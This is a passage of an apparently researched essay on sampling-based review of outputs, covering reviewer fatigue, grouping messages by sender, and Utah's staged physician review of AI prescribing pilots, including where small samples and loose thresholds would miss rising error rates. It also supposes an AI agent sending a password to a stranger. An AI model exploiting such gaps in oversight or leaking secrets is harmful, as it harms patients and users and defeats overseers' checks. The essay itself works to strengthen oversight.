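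The same data come from a trial of an easy way to deal with fatigue. In half of the trial, the second expert went through each batch in the opposite order, so that the two would not both be tired when they reached the same woman. Reversing the order made no difference, as one would expect if the experts weren't getting worse as they worked through a batch.

In a Norwegian study of 610,104 women, the number of cancers detected fell by 5 percent and the number of false alarms by 19 percent over the first 100 cases of a radiologist's session. This looks more like radiologists becoming less willing to call women back than like a simple loss of attention.

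These experts chose when to rest, so they could stop when they felt tired. A prison employee with a quota can't do that. Anthropic's testers became much worse at blocking dangerous commands after 50 requests. Letting reviewers take breaks when they want them seems sensible, but there seems to be less reason to expect a fixed timetable to raise recall. Rotating people out of the job altogether, as the federal prisons did every three months, is harder to defend.

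### Reading everything from one sender

The argument for grouping messages by sender seems to rest more on cases such as Nidal Hasan's than on experiments. Grouping helps when messages need to be read together. If a clue is split across two messages from the same sender, staff who read a random tenth of all messages have a 1 percent chance of seeing both. If they instead read everything from a random tenth of senders, the chance is 10 percent.

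Grouping messages by sender is worse for catching messages that are incriminating on their own. Someone who sends sixteen of them has an 81 percent chance of having at least one reviewed if staff pick messages individually, but only a 10 percent chance if they pick senders. Grouping also makes a sample less useful for estimating rates, because a thousand messages from 50 people are less varied than the same number from a thousand people.

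A good compromise is to pick messages individually and read the sender's recent history whenever one looks suspicious. If that history is 20 messages long, reading it adds about 20 minutes per flagged message, or about 33 hours for a hundred. The reviewer should still judge the later messages by what they say. The Washington investigator decided after two messages that Hasan was doing research, and someone who starts with that theory could read sixteen more without changing it.

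### Utah's acne prescriptions

Reviewers can also check everything at first and then check less as a system builds a good record. In October 2026, Nolla Health began offering AI-written acne prescriptions in Utah. Its app scores a patient's acne from photographs and chooses from eight creams and gels, according to HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026).

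In Utah, physicians approve every AI prescription for the first 100 patients before it goes to a pharmacy. The state's rules, set out in the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*, require two physicians to approve each of these prescriptions independently. For the next 400 patients, the AI sends prescriptions directly to the pharmacy, and physicians review all of them afterwards, once a week. After that, physicians check a sample of at least 10 percent once a month.

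Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) gives two conditions for moving to the next stage. Physicians must agree with at least 95 percent of the AI's prescriptions, and the AI must catch every "hard stop", a patient it has to refuse or refer to a physician. Hard stops include minors, pregnant women and people with severe acne.

The sampling formula shows how much each stage can reveal. The table assumes that each patient has one prescription and that physicians notice every serious error. The monthly volumes are invented.

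| Stage | Prescriptions checked | Highest serious error rate consistent with finding none |
|---|---|---|
| First 100 patients | 100 | 3.0% |
| Next 400 patients | 400 | 0.7% |
| Both stages together | 500 | 0.6% |
| One month's 10% sample, if Nolla issues 1,000 prescriptions | 100 | 3.0% |
| One month's 10% sample, if Nolla issues 200 prescriptions | 20 | 14% |

If Nolla has few patients, the last stage is the least likely to detect a rise in serious errors. If the AI began making serious errors in 5 percent of cases, a sample of 20 would have about a one in three chance of containing none. Requiring a minimum number of checks would be safer than requiring a minimum percentage. Utah could require physicians to check 100 prescriptions a month, or all of them if there are fewer.

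The 95 percent rule is also fairly loose when applied to 100 cases. If physicians would disagree with an AI 8 percent of the time in the long run, it would still have an 18 percent chance of passing. The state's general description of its rules calls for hundreds of cases, which would make such an AI less likely to pass.

A perfect record on hard stops may mean even less. If the AI should have stopped only five of the first 100 patients, a system that misses nearly half of such patients could still catch all five by chance. Invented patients would be a much better test, because auditors could submit a hundred fictional cases of pregnant women in an afternoon. Utah says that outside auditors stress-test the safeguards of its pilots, and those tests may well include invented patients.

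Agreement with a physician is an imperfect measure of the AI's accuracy. A physician who sees the AI's choice first may accept it out of automation bias, and two good physicians may choose different creams. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Regulatory Relief Process* therefore asks companies to compare the AI's disagreements with physicians to the physicians' disagreements with each other. Nolla can make this comparison at no extra cost during the first stage, as long as the two physicians decide separately.

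An earlier Utah pilot shows how much the measure matters. Doctronic, a company whose AI renews existing prescriptions, said at the start that its system matched physicians' treatment plans 99 percent of the time, according to Deseret News (2026). But in five months of results from the pilot itself, reviewing physicians agreed with 91 percent of the renewals the AI recommended, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. In the other 9 percent, they wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. That doesn't mean the renewals would have done harm, but it does mean that physicians reviewing every case were still adding something.

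Doctronic could originally apply to relax review after 250 prescriptions in total, but Utah has since changed the requirement to 250 in each group of medicines. If the original 250 had been spread evenly over ten groups, 25 error-free prescriptions in a group would have left an upper limit of 11 percent on that group's error rate. With 250 error-free prescriptions, the limit is 1.2 percent.

### When should full review come back?

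In Utah, a severe adverse event, a critical system failure or a data breach brings back full review. The company must report the incident within 24 hours and stop the AI from prescribing on its own. This is a reasonable rule for dangerous drugs, but a bad acne prescription will rarely cause a severe adverse event, so the AI's error rate could triple without bringing back full review.

A trigger based on the monthly sample would detect problems sooner. For example, full review could resume whenever physicians disagree with ten or more of 100 sampled prescriptions. If the true disagreement rate stayed at 5 percent, this would happen by chance in about 3 percent of months, or once in three years. If the rate rose to 15 percent, the rule would detect the change in the first month 94 percent of the time. A single missed hard stop should probably also trigger full review, since Utah allows none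 when a company wants to advance.

Full review should also resume when the system changes. A clean record on 500 prescriptions is weak evidence that a new version of the AI will perform well, or that the current one will do so with a new drug or a different group of patients. TechTarget reports that Michelle Mello of Stanford has warned that companies may make significant changes to a tool after its approval without facing the same scrutiny again.

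### Before release or afterwards?

Reviewing messages before release delays all of them, including the harmless majority. A patient whose prescription renewal sits in a queue may run out of medicine. Reviewing afterwards avoids the delay, but each mistake stays in effect until someone finds it.

Reviewing prescriptions afterwards is defensible for acne creams because the most likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, which presumably clear up when the patient stops using the cream. During the second stage, a physician should see a bad prescription within about a week. In the final stage it could take a month, and physicians may never see nine in ten prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy says it is less willing to test a use of AI when the harm from a wrong answer is greater and harder to undo. Nolla's AI is not allowed to prescribe pills, including isotretinoin,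 a stronger acne drug.

Some mistakes can't be undone. Once a convoy's sailing date has reached the enemy, a censor gains little by finding the letter. An AI agent's edit to a file is easy to reverse, but if the agent sends a password to a stranger, the company can only change the password and hope that nobody has used it. By contrast, OpenAI was able to withdraw three faulty manuscripts the next day, and the main loss was some mathematicians' time.

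If staff check a random tenth of messages before release, they stop at most a tenth of the harmful ones. If they check the same tenth afterwards, they stop none, but they can still look for the same mistakes in other messages. For example, a physician who notices that the AI has overlooked a certain allergy can have the company search its records and call every patient affected. This works well for repeated, reversible errors, but it doesn't help once a secret has leaked.

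Sampling messages, whether before or after release, is poor protection against irreversible harm. An institution has to review every message of the dangerous kind before release. If it lacks the staff, it has to allow fewer such messages, as the British army did with its printed postcards.
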